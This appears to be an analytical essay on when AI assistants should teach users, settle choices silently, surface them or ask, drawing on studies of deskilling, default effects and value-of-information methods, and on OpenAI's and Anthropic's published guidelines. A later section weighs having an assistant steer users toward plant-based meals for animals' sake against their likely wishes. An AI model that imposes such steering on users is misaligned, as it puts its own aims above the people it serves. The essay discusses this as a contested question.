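Chess comes closer to testing choices themselves, because a player picks one of many legal moves and then sees what follows. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes a three-month experiment in which more than 200 chess club members trained with an AI tutor. All received automatic tips at important moments, and one randomly chosen group could also request help at any time, including the best next move.

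Players with only the automatic tips improved by 64%, and those who could also ask for help improved by 30%. The gap remained weeks after training ended. At first, players asked for help sparingly, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Strong players did this too. Many understood that asking so often would hurt their learning, and some said they enjoyed the games less. Both groups had AI tips, so the experiment can't show how either kind of help compares with none.

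The timing of help may also matter. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players did better in later games after seeking AI feedback on failures and worse after seeking it on successes, yet they were far more likely to seek it on successes. A player who has just lost has a decision to re-examine, like the daughter watching her guest squint. But palettes for a family restaurant can't be ranked the way a chess engine ranks moves.

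### Whether experts lose what they have

These experiments all concern learning or short-term performance. There is much less evidence that experienced people lose a skill. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, identifies one study with direct evidence, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI, before and after their centres introduced AI to help detect growths. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors were not randomly assigned, and a change in patients or season could have contributed to the drop.

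A Norwegian trial did not find that doctors lost skill after using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The six experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors' final rate did not differ significantly from their initial rate.

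The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI by the time the researchers tested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it in other procedures. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear after AI is removed, but they also cite a three-year study in which unaided detection held up after AI was introduced. Their trial was too small to rule out a modest lasting decline.

Training with AI may even improve skill. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI detection later performed better on their own, but the study covered only six doctors. Spotting a growth is also a matter of perception, so these results are weak evidence about whether somebody who stops choosing layouts becomes worse at it.

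### Judging what a model produces

Experienced programmers who direct models still use what they know. *Vibe coding* (Sarkar and Drosos, 2025) analysed about eight and a half hours of video in which programmers built software by prompting and explained what they were doing. One saw that an application was trying to connect to the wrong database and corrected the setting by hand. Another rejected code that called nonexistent functions. One also removed features that worked but did not belong in the design, which required judging choices that nobody had asked the model to make.

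These programmers were performing for an audience, and there were only five videos, none by a beginner. In *Exploring Student-AI Interactions in Vibe Coding*, Geng, Mulla and colleagues (2025) watched nine beginners and ten advanced students build a budgeting application on Replit. Only about 7% of the students' recorded actions involved looking at code or error logs. Vague reports of a failure, such as "it's still not working", made up 29% of beginners' prompts on average, compared with 8% for advanced students. Seven of the advanced students pointed the model to particular code, but only one beginner did.

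Expertise therefore seems to help people judge and redirect a model. These studies can't show that directing a model builds or preserves that expertise, because the experienced programmers probably acquired much of it by writing code themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) makes the same point about workplace data, in which it is much easier to see people using existing skills than forming new ones. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps only the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts.

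### Whether an assistant should teach unasked

Liu and colleagues compare an assistant with a mentor. When a student keeps bringing in problems, a mentor will eventually stop solving them and talk about learning. Current assistants rarely do this, and Liu and colleagues want developers to design them to support people's long-term abilities as well as the task at hand.

But most users have not asked to be taught. The restaurateur doesn't expect a lesson from her plumber, and if an assistant makes her attempt a layout before it will help, it puts its own idea of her development ahead of her request. It may also misjudge her, since she may already know the subject or need the time for her kitchen. Requiring the attempt seems paternalistic when she has shown no wish to learn.

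The chess experiment complicates that objection, because the players wanted to improve and still asked for moves, knowing that doing so would hold them back. Hamsa Bastani, who worked on both the school and chess experiments, favours limits such as a 30-second delay before a hint or a fixed number of requests per session. These limits serve a goal the players had when they joined, but the experiment doesn't justify imposing them on somebody who only wants a website.

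People may also be able to judge the trade-off for themselves. Contractor and Reyes asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their scores on the later test. Students who had worked without AI expected a gain of 25.5 percentage points, but the real gain was 3.9. Students who had been free to use AI estimated 3.0. Experience seems to have corrected the optimism, at least on average and for a short task. But the chess players show that knowing about the trade-off may not be enough to change what people do.

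People who constantly delegate a kind of choice may lose the ability to make it, and then an assistant can't hand it back to them just by asking. If the restaurateur has let the assistant handle bookings for five years and it then asks whether to charge guests a deposit, she may say yes only because it listed that option first. In its summary of Shen and Tamkin's trial, Anthropic argues more broadly that people will still need the skill to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

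This argument justifies only limited teaching. The restaurateur needs to know that a deposit discourages no-shows but may also put some guests off. The assistant can tell her that in a sentence when the choice comes up, without teaching her how to program a booking system.

How the assistant phrases that sentence may matter. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment on recommending exercises in which contrastive explanations improved people's later decisions without AI, compared with explanations of the recommended option alone. A contrastive explanation gives the reasons one option is better than another the person might have picked. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) examines another approach, giving people feedback that helps them regulate their own use of AI. Shen and Tamkin also point to optional learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. These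 avoid paternalism because users choose to turn them on, but they don't help people who never find the setting.

### How the user's aim changes the answer

If the restaurateur says she needs the site by Friday, the assistant should build it and explain only the choices she will have to live with, such as the booking provider's commission. If she wants to update the menu herself every week, the assistant can teach her that one skill by showing her how to make the change and letting her try it. It can make the remaining choices itself.

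If she is taking an evening course in web design, a finished site defeats her purpose. The assistant could ask her to pick a layout, let her see how it looks on a phone and then explain what went wrong. The experiments with hints and the finding that chess players learn from feedback on their failures give some support for this approach, but nobody has yet tested it on choices of layout or colour.

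In most requests, users don't state their aim. "Solve this" may come from a bookkeeper who needs a figure or a pupil who has an exam next week, and an assistant that treats both alike is making an assumption about one of them. Someone who asks for a website probably wants the site itself rather than a lesson in building one. The assistant can finish it and offer to explain a choice, and the owner can easily ignore the offer.

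A person's aim can also conflict with a later request. Suppose a chess player says that she wants to improve, and ten minutes later asks for the best move. The assistant could remind her of the goal and ask which move she is considering, but still give her the answer if she insists. This respects her goal while letting her set it aside, and it fits Anthropic's test of whether a user would, on reflection, endorse relying on the assistant. Conflicts are harder to resolve when two people have different aims. A web agency may want its trainee to deliver a site by the afternoon, while the trainee wants to learn how to build one, and the assistant may have instructions only from the agency.

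## When to settle a detail, show it or ask

Even when an assistant knows what its user is trying to achieve, it has to decide for each open choice whether to settle it silently, show her what it chose, or ask her to decide. A silent guess may be wrong, a notice takes time to read, and a question interrupts her. If the assistant estimates these drawbacks in the same unit, such as minutes of her time, it can pick the option with the lowest expected loss.

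### A rule for a single choice

Let p be the chance that the assistant's guess suits the user, and L the loss if a wrong guess stands. Reading a notice costs s. If the guess is wrong, the user catches the error with probability d and repairs it at a cost of r. A question costs q, which covers both the interruption and the answer. The expected costs are:

- settle silently: (1 − p)L
- surface: s + (1 − p)(dr + (1 − d)L)
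- ask: q

A silent guess causes no loss when it is right. Showing the user a notice adds a loss of s whether the guess is right or wrong. If it is wrong, she either repairs it or misses it and bears the full loss from the error. Asking causes a fixed loss, assuming she gives a correct and complete answer.

The rule is an illustration, as are the numbers in the three cases below. In each case, reading a notice takes 0.2 minutes, a question takes 1 minute, and the user catches 80% of the wrong guesses she sees in a notice.

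| Open choice | p | L | r | Settle | Surface | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A spacing value | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.225 | 1 | Settle |
| A site's tone | 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.0 | 0.56 | 1 | Surface |
| A non-refundable booking | 0.9 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10.2 | 1 | Ask |

The restaurateur's assistant should therefore choose the website's spacing itself, write the text in the tone it thinks she wants and tell her which tone it chose, and ask before it books a non-refundable hotel room for a wine fair.

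Surfacing a detail is better than settling it only when s is less than (1 − p)d(L − r), so a notice helps only if repairing a mistake is less trouble than living with it. This rules out a notice for the spacing and the booking. An awkward gap on the page is as much trouble for her to fix as to leave, and the money for the hotel room is already spent by the time she reads the notice. A notice can help with the tone, where catching a mistake saves her eight minutes.

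Asking beats settling when q is less than (1 − p)L. For the booking, this is true whenever the assistant is less than 99% sure. Asking never beats settling for the spacing, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong wastes only half a minute. For the tone, the assistant should ask if p is below about 0.78, show the choice if p is between 0.78 and 0.97, and settle it silently above that.

### Horvitz's thresholds

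This way of reasoning about assistants is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) set out twelve principles for software that acts on its own guesses but lets the user take over. They include weighing the benefits and drawbacks of acting under uncertainty, asking about key uncertainties without bothering the user needlessly, and limiting the harm from poor guesses.

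Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on the result, it did nothing, asked her, or filled in an appointment and displayed it for editing. Horvitz gave each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. If p is now the probability that she has the goal G, the expected utility of taking the action A is

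p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, not G)

The formulas for asking and for doing nothing have the same form. Each gives a straight line when plotted against p, and the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one. The 99% in the booking case is one such threshold.

The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted action is worse when she is deep in other work, so the program should be surer before it acts. If she is in a hurry, failing to act is worse, so the threshold falls. LookOut's users could also set the thresholds themselves.

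Horvitz recommended doing less when uncertain, an option the three-way rule lacks. When LookOut couldn't work out the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar to the most likely week. An assistant that doesn't know which of two hotels the restaurateur would prefer could similarly prepare a shortlist without booking either.

### What a question is worth

Decision theorists had worked out how to value a question by the 1960s. The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this to language models and write the value of a question as

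VoI = V_post − V

Here V is the expected utility of the best action now. V_post is the expected utility of the best action after the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The assistant subtracts each question's burden on the user from its value, asks the question with the highest result, and acts once no question's value exceeds its burden. A question about the hotel room is worth 10 minutes, because a silent guess would lose the user that much time on average. A question about the tone is worth only 0.56 minutes, because the assistant could show the user its guess instead.

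A simpler method, asking whenever confidence falls below a fixed level, ignores the stakes. Dong and colleagues compared it with the value-of-information method in a guessing game in which naming an animal earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, the value-of-information method scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best fixed confidence level. Across four tasks and a range of penalties, the value-of-information method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

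When deciding whether to ask the user about a detail, an assistant should consider whether the answer would change what it does, as well as how unsure it is. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) includes a planning task about blending candy. A planner with an outdated price for glucose syrup would expect a profit of $3,250 instead of $2,800, but the best blend is the same at either price, so asking about it would not improve the choice. An outdated price for maltose leads to the wrong blend, so that price is worth asking about.

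*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for user corrections after the assistant acts, which is close to surfacing. In a question-answering test with a small model, the assistant using the paper's method asked less once corrections were possible and needed fewer clarifications overall. Assistants using the comparison methods all asked more.

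In simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, the method satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, while a model trained for the task satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. Models simulated the users in these tests, and the method looks only one question ahead, so it is not yet clear how well it would work with people.

### When the assistant misjudges its guess

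The rule depends on a good estimate of p. Suppose the assistant is 99.5% sure which hotel room the restaurateur wants but is right only 90% of the time in such cases. It will estimate the expected loss from settling at half a minute and book without asking, when the true figure is 10 minutes. A similar mistake hardly matters for the spacing, because even if p were 0.5 instead of 0.95, the expected loss from settling would be 0.25 minutes, still the smallest of any response.

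Overconfidence therefore does the most harm when the stakes are high, which is also when the threshold is hardest to apply, because the assistant has to distinguish 98.5% from 99.5%. Overconfidence is also likely, because preference training can make a model favor its common answers too strongly, and a model that estimated p from its own output probabilities would then set p too high for those answers. Capping p at 0.95 is a simple precaution that would keep the assistant from ever silently settling a choice whose loss exceeds 20 minutes.

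Tang and colleagues avoid probabilities altogether. They value a missing fact by its minimax regret, which is the loss that the safest plan could still incur when the planner doesn't know whether the fact holds. For a plan x with loss ℓ, the regret is

Δ = min over x of max{ℓ(x, fact false), ℓ(x, fact true)}

If the restaurateur's assistant compared worst cases in this way, it would still settle the spacing, where it could lose at most half a minute. It would ask about the booking and also about the tone, because a wrong guess about tone loses her 3.8 minutes on average, even with a notice. Asking about tone would avoid that loss, but she would spend a minute on a question when nine times out of ten her answer would confirm the guess.

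### Why people keep what they are given

The 80% figure for d may be optimistic. In the tone case, surfacing is no better than settling silently if the user catches only a quarter of the wrong guesses. Psychologists and economists have studied the similar question of how often people keep a preselected option.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. In studies of yes-or-no choices, preselecting an option raised the share of people who ended up with it by 27 percentage points on average. Effects varied widely across the 58 datasets, with 46 significantly positive, ten not significant and two significantly negative.

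People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because they see it as something they already have and would lose by switching, or because changing it takes effort. Defaults had larger effects in studies where the first two explanations seemed to apply. Effort made no detectable difference, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch. The evidence for all three explanations is indirect, because two coders judged from each study's design which ones were likely to apply.

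A preselected option can also hide what people would choose if asked. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) describes an organ donation study in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donating was the default, and 42% when the default was not to donate. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% agreed. So nearly half of the people who would have donated if asked seem to have kept the default of not donating.

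Some researchers doubt that effects like these are as large as the published studies suggest. Defaults are one kind of nudge, which changes how a choice is presented but leaves every option open. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed a large collection of nudge studies, adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. The average effect fell from 0.43 standard deviations to 0.04. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, and the evidence was too weak to decide whether an effect exists. Jachimowicz and colleagues had found no sign that publication bias inflated the effect of defaults, though they warned that their test was unreliable when results vary as much as these did.

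An assistant's guesses probably benefit from the strongest of these mechanisms, because users come to it for its judgement and are likely to read its choices as advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people were much less willing to withhold judgement when they had AI advice, even when the advice was wrong. Paying people for correct answers didn't remove this effect, but it made them more likely to override the advice. Users may therefore catch more errors when they can see that something is at stake.

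A user who catches an error may still find it hard to repair. Tang and colleagues had 19 people respond to an AI planner's proposals. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies didn't include the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. The participants had a tool that checked each plan for them, so the result applies to r and not to d. If the restaurateur only tells the assistant that the tone is wrong, she may have to read several more versions.

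Assistants also accept defaults. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) tested three AI models that choose between options without generating text. When a product was preselected, they chose it in 97.5% to 99.9% of runs. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that language models followed a default more often when it was worded like an instruction and less often when it was worded like permission. An agent that buys the restaurateur a train ticket might therefore keep the insurance the seller preselected, mistaking the seller's preference for hers.

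### When the user has no preference yet

If the restaurateur hasn't formed a view about her palette, p has no clear meaning, because she has no preference for the guess to match. If asked directly, she may only improvise an answer. The assistant can instead show her a few contrasting versions, or make a choice and label it provisional. Both take longer than asking, so they are worthwhile only for choices she is likely to care about once she sees the options.

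Settling the choice for her can also make her slower to form a preference. Donkers, Dellaert and colleagues, in *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, argue that people learn about their tastes from their own decisions. Someone who deliberately picks an expensive, high-quality option may conclude that she cares about quality and pick a similar one next time. Accepting the same option as a default takes less thought, so it should affect later choices less. Their three experiments and a field study with a car manufacturer supported this. They also cite research in which people who had accepted a default later wanted more strongly to switch.

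If the restaurateur keeps the terracotta palette, that is therefore only weak evidence that she likes terracotta. If the assistant stores terracotta as a preference, it will overestimate p the next time it chooses a colour for her. Picking a palette from several would be stronger evidence of what she likes.

### When choosing matters in itself

Suppose the restaurateur is giving a toast at her daughter's wedding. The assistant might be able to write one that she and all the guests would love, so that p is close to 1, but she may want to find the words herself. The rule therefore needs another term, v, for the value she places on making the choice, which is added to the expected loss from both settling and surfacing. If v is 5 minutes, handing the choice back has the lowest expected loss, however good the assistant's guess is.

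The assistant can't work out v from how accurate its guesses are, because v differs between people. One owner may want to choose every photograph, while another may be glad never to see them. The assistant can find out by asking once about a whole group of choices, such as whether the owner would like to pick the photographs, instead of asking about each one.

### Many small questions

Answering one question might take a minute, but answering forty takes forty minutes, and the later answers will probably be careless. *Order in Product Customization Decisions* (Levav, Heitmann and colleagues, 2010) reports field experiments with buyers of custom-made suits and cars. Changing the order of the choices changed how often buyers accepted the default, and with it the design they ended up with and the price they paid for the car. This may be because demanding choices early on leave buyers with less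 patience for the rest.

Batching questions reduces the time each one takes. Suppose the interruption takes 0.7 of the minute and the answer takes 0.3. Ten separate questions then take 10 minutes, but ten in one message take 3.7 minutes, or 0.37 each. Asking about the tone in that message takes less time than surfacing it, which takes 0.56 minutes. The spacing still isn't worth asking about, because including it would add 0.3 minutes to save 0.025.

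The best time to ask a batch of questions depends on what is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from tasks and supplied them at fixed points while AI agents worked. In one set of tasks, when the missing detail concerned the goal, at least one of three attempts succeeded 78% of the time if the detail arrived a tenth of the way through, 50% if it arrived three tenths of the way through, and 39% if it arrived seven tenths of the way through, compared with 40% without clarification. Details about which data to use lost their value more slowly. Some of these results rest on only a few cases, but they support asking what a site is for before building it and leaving a question about the menu file until later.

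If the assistant asks everything in one early message, one answer can make another question pointless. In a transport task from Tang and colleagues, a planner who knew only the official records could lose up to 35% by not knowing that one vehicle had to return early, but a planner who knew all the other missing facts could lose only 0.7%. Similarly, if the restaurateur doesn't take reservations, she doesn't need to compare booking systems. The assistant can avoid asking her about things that no longer matter by starting with a few questions about the purpose of the site and sending a second batch if necessary.

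### A default given to millions

The number of users doesn't change the rule by itself. If ten million people receive a silently chosen spacing value, they lose 250,000 minutes in total, but asking them all would take ten million minutes. Collective harm arises when one person's result depends on what others have received, as when restaurants' sites look alike or many programs fail together because they share a library. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that talking with an AI also made different people's choices more alike. No single user bears enough of this kind of harm to object, so her L doesn't include it.

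The company behind the assistant can take it into account by varying the assistant's choices, which does little harm when the choices are small. When 60% of owners want a serif typeface, an assistant that picks each typeface as often as owners want it, instead of always picking the serif, guesses wrong 48% of the time rather than 40%. If a wrong typeface wastes half a minute, each owner loses an extra 2.4 seconds on average. Random variation would be much harder to justify for a payment provider, where a poor match could waste days of an owner's time.

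A choice can also directly harm other people. For example, guests may be harmed if the site keeps their details too long. If the assistant considers only the harm to the restaurateur, it may decide how long to keep the details without mentioning it, when it should have raised the question.

### Likely wishes, neutrality or ethical aims

People disagree about whether a default should take harm to others into account. A user who asks for a quick dinner idea hasn't ruled meat in or out. Most people eat meat, so an assistant that follows the user's likely wish might suggest chicken. Some animal welfare advocates want it to suggest a plant-based dish unless the user asks for something else. They argue that no suggestion is neutral, since a default that copies common habits reinforces them, and that an assistant with hundreds of millions of users has a large effect on how many animals people eat.

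Suppose that chicken suits 90% of users and lentils suit 60%, and that asking for another idea takes half a minute. On average, suggesting chicken then takes up 3 seconds of a user's time and suggesting lentils takes up 12, a difference of nine seconds. Anyone who gives much weight to the chicken's welfare will think lentils are worth the extra nine seconds. It is harder to agree on who may set that weight. If a company sets it for all of its users, the same method could serve a food manufacturer that pays for placement or a government that wants to discourage dissent.

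Trust is a further difficulty. Defaults work partly because people take them as advice in their own interest, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite research in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them. *Transparent by Design, Usable in Practice?* (Schott, Hienert and Kern, 2026) reports a small study of an AI shopping adviser in which two of seven participants raised the possibility that such tools might steer them towards more expensive laptops. Users who discover that the dinner suggestion serves an aim other than theirs may wonder whether the hotel suggestion does too.

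An assistant can't stay neutral about diet if it suggests only one dish. It could ask about the user's diet, which gives the user a question to answer, or offer both a lentil dish and a chicken dish, which takes a few more seconds to read. Offering both probably satisfies most people who eat meat and most who don't, although the dish listed first keeps some advantage. It also avoids the problem in the organ donation study, where the default hid what many participants would have chosen.

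Disclosure is the usual compromise for people who want defaults to serve ethical aims. The review *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosing the intent among the ways to make a default more legitimate, and considers whether such changes make the default less effective. They may not always do so, since *Beyond Standard Defaults* reports that giving a reason for an environmentally friendly default increased purchases by reducing people's resistance to being steered.

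The size of the benefit is also uncertain. Jachimowicz and colleagues found smaller effects for environmental choices than for others, and *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* argues that nudges in general may be much less effective than their supporters believe. If so, a plant-based default would spare fewer animals than its advocates hope, but it would also interfere less with what users eat.

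The case for an ethical default is strongest when the request leaves the choice open, the user can change the default in seconds, and the assistant gives its reason. Suggesting lentils, with a note that they avoid meat for the animals' sake, meets all three conditions. If the restaurateur asks for help describing her duck confit, she has already chosen the duck, and replacing it with lentils would override her decision.

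## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their assistants to do

OpenAI's public Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describe how each company wants its models to behave, including how they should treat choices the user leaves open. *Claude’s Constitution* covers Anthropic's general-access models but not all of its specialized ones. Both companies use these documents in training, though a model may still fall short of what they describe.

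Anthropic's constitution dates from January 2026. OpenAI revises its Model Spec every few months, most recently on October 29, 2026, when it regrouped the rules under five values. Under these values, the model should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

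The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec covers unclear requests in detail, with sample conversations that OpenAI labels as compliant or as violations (OpenAI, 2025). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. However, OpenAI moved and reworded a good deal of the text, so some of the 2025 examples may have changed.

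### When OpenAI wants a guess and when it wants a question

If the user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions where appropriate. The model should weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question, which is the expected-cost rule without numbers. Before asking, it should look for the answer in the conversation, in the user's files or on the web. If a question would be trivial, it should state an assumption that the user can correct.

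OpenAI's examples show roughly when the model should make an assumption and when it should ask. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should list those in Rochester, New York, and offer to look at a different Rochester if she meant one. Replying only with a question about which Rochester she means counts as a violation. If she asks for the roster of "the giants", the model should ask which team she means, unless the model's memory shows that she follows the San Francisco Giants. The name fits two American teams and a Japanese one. If she wants help with a Valentine's card for her husband, the model should also ask questions, about the tone and about memories she might include. Writing a generic card straight away is a violation.

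Rochester and the Giants are both ambiguous names, and OpenAI doesn't explain why it treats them differently. The likely reason is that Rochester, New York, is much larger than other cities with that name, while no single Giants team is clearly the one most people mean. The card differs from both because only the user knows the missing details. On the restaurateur's website, choosing which language visitors see first is like the Rochester case, and the family's story is like the card.

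The advice changes when a program, rather than a person, will read the output. A developer who asks for Python code to be translated into JavaScript, with only the code returned, should get it without being asked a clarifying question. In OpenAI's example, the model assumes that the code will run in Node.js, a system for running JavaScript outside a browser, and notes this in a code comment, so only someone who opens the file will see the assumption.

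### Agreeing on what an agent may do

In September 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents that act in the world. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compare such an agent to a consultant working for a client under a scope of work. The agent and the user need a shared understanding of which sub-goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or using data, and when the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

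In the main example, a user asks the assistant to plan a business trip to London for March 15–18. She wants a hotel near Canary Wharf, flights from San Francisco and ground transport, and tells the assistant to go ahead and book everything through her saved travel account. In the compliant reply, before booking anything, the assistant proposes flights that arrive on March 15 and return on March 18, three nights near Canary Wharf, transfers, a budget of up to $4,000, and a 24-hour deadline for all the reservations. It says it will assume she prefers non-stop flights, then asks for corrections and permission to start.

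The user had not mentioned a budget, a deadline or non-stop flights. The assistant tells her about all three choices in one message and leaves the decision to spend the money to her. She could still miss that arriving in London on March 15 probably means leaving San Francisco on March 14, because most flights land the next day and the assistant doesn't mention it. People also tend to keep defaults like the $4,000, and she might have named a lower figure if the assistant had asked her for one.

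OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to ask for confirmation at every step, because asking repeatedly about trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". It cites no evidence for this, but if it is right, each question makes the user's later answers less careful, an effect the expected-cost rule leaves out. A restaurateur who has approved nine harmless changes to her menu page may approve the tenth without reading it, even if it publishes her guests' phone numbers.

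Product settings can also establish the scope. If a programmer has turned on a setting that applies changes automatically and asks the assistant to fix a memory leak, it should edit the code directly and explain what it changed. The assistant has to stay within the scope unless it asks for a wider one and gets it, even when going further seems to be in the user's interest. Every scope also has a time limit, after which the assistant has to stop until somebody confirms a new scope.

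Within the scope, the assistant should prefer actions that are easy to reverse. In another example, a user asks it to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. The assistant should offer to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. This is slightly different from what she asked for, but the assistant tells her so and lets her refuse.

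### Which rules a user or developer can change

OpenAI gives each rule one of five levels of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Nobody can override a root rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can set system-level rules. Many of the rules that matter for choices the user leaves open are defaults at the two lowest levels. A user-level default applies until a developer or user explicitly overrides it, while context alone, including the user's history, can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. She doesn't mention swearing, but her request is enough to override the guideline against it.

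| Rule | Level in October 2025 | What can set it aside |
|---|---|---|
| Stay within the agreed scope | Root | Nothing, though the user can agree to a wider scope |
| Limit side effects and report them | Root (user level since October 2026) | Since October 2026, an explicit instruction |
| Don't mislead, including by omission | User | An explicit instruction |
| Don't change what the user didn't ask to change | User | An explicit instruction |
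| Weigh a question against a guess | Guideline | Context |
| Go beyond the obvious in creative work | Guideline | Context |

The distinction matters when an assistant remembers things about its user. If it has stored a note that she prefers short answers, it can reasonably ask fewer questions, because the rule about questions is only a guideline. But it should not use the note as a reason to leave out a fact that would materially change her understanding, because she hasn't explicitly agreed to that. Some models in Cahyono's memory experiment made this mistake.

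The October 2026 edition adds several pages on using context. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of her request or revealing private information. Where possible, it should work the information in silently or naturally. This spares her constant reminders of what the assistant remembers. But the model can then apply an old preference to a new choice without her noticing, which leaves her unable to correct it.

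OpenAI's user-level rule against misleading people is the closest it comes to a general rule on telling users about the choices an assistant made. The model should be forthright about its actions, especially anything that "a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential". If there is a lot to report, the model should summarize the main points and offer a fuller record on request. For the restaurateur's site, that would mean mentioning the booking provider's commission but not the typeface.

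But a developer can explicitly override this rule. A website builder that earns a fee from the booking provider could tell the model not to mention it. OpenAI notes that using a model to mislead people can break its separate usage policies, so the builder might lose its account, but the model would still comply. The restaurateur normally can't see the builder's instructions, so she wouldn't know this protection was missing.

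### How Anthropic wants Claude to read a request

Anthropic's constitution relies more on judgement than on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Model Spec, and thinks the latest revision of the Spec may have widened the gap. To be helpful, Claude has to pay attention to five things about the person it is working for.

Anthropic tells Claude to interpret a user's immediate desires, the specific results she wants from a conversation, "neither too literally nor too liberally". If she asks for a word that means happy, she may well want several to choose from, so giving just one is too literal. Rewriting an essay's content is too liberal when she asked Claude to improve its flow, because she probably doesn't want radical changes.

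A user's final goals are the reasons behind her request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily to fix them, because she might not want changes she didn't request.

Background desiderata are standards a response should meet even though the user would probably never think to mention them. The constitution's example is that Claude shouldn't switch away from the programming language the user is using. Similarly, the restaurateur wouldn't think to specify that the prices on her website should match those on her printed menu.

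Respect for autonomy means accepting the user's right to decide matters within her own life and purview. If she wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is unwise, Claude can voice its concerns but should then try to fix the bug her way. Companies that build products on Claude have a similar right to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. Concern for wellbeing means giving weight to the user's long-term flourishing. If she mentions that her boss will fire her unless the code works, Claude might notice her stress and consider whether to address it.

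The last two can conflict, particularly when someone relies on Claude for work she could learn to do herself. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

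This test respects people who just want the work done, but it requires Claude to predict what users would think after reflecting, which they may not know themselves. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes from OpenAI's new edition, the model may help users reflect, for instance on an angry email they might regret sending, but it must not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". Anthropic similarly warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

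Anthropic recognizes that waiting for an answer during a long task can waste a lot of time. It asks Claude to look for ways to keep working, such as asking the question while it carries on, or making its choices clear and reversible. Claude should be most willing to pause just before an action that could destroy something. OpenAI gives much the same advice but puts more emphasis on agreeing on limits beforehand.

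### Improving an essay under both documents

Suppose a student asks for help with the flow of her essay on self-driving cars, which concludes that "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, a grammar edit deleted that "perhaps", so the conclusion no longer expressed doubt. Neither company wants its assistant to do this. Anthropic would consider the deletion a substantive edit, which she didn't ask for, and OpenAI tells its models to change only what the user asked them to change when they transform a text.

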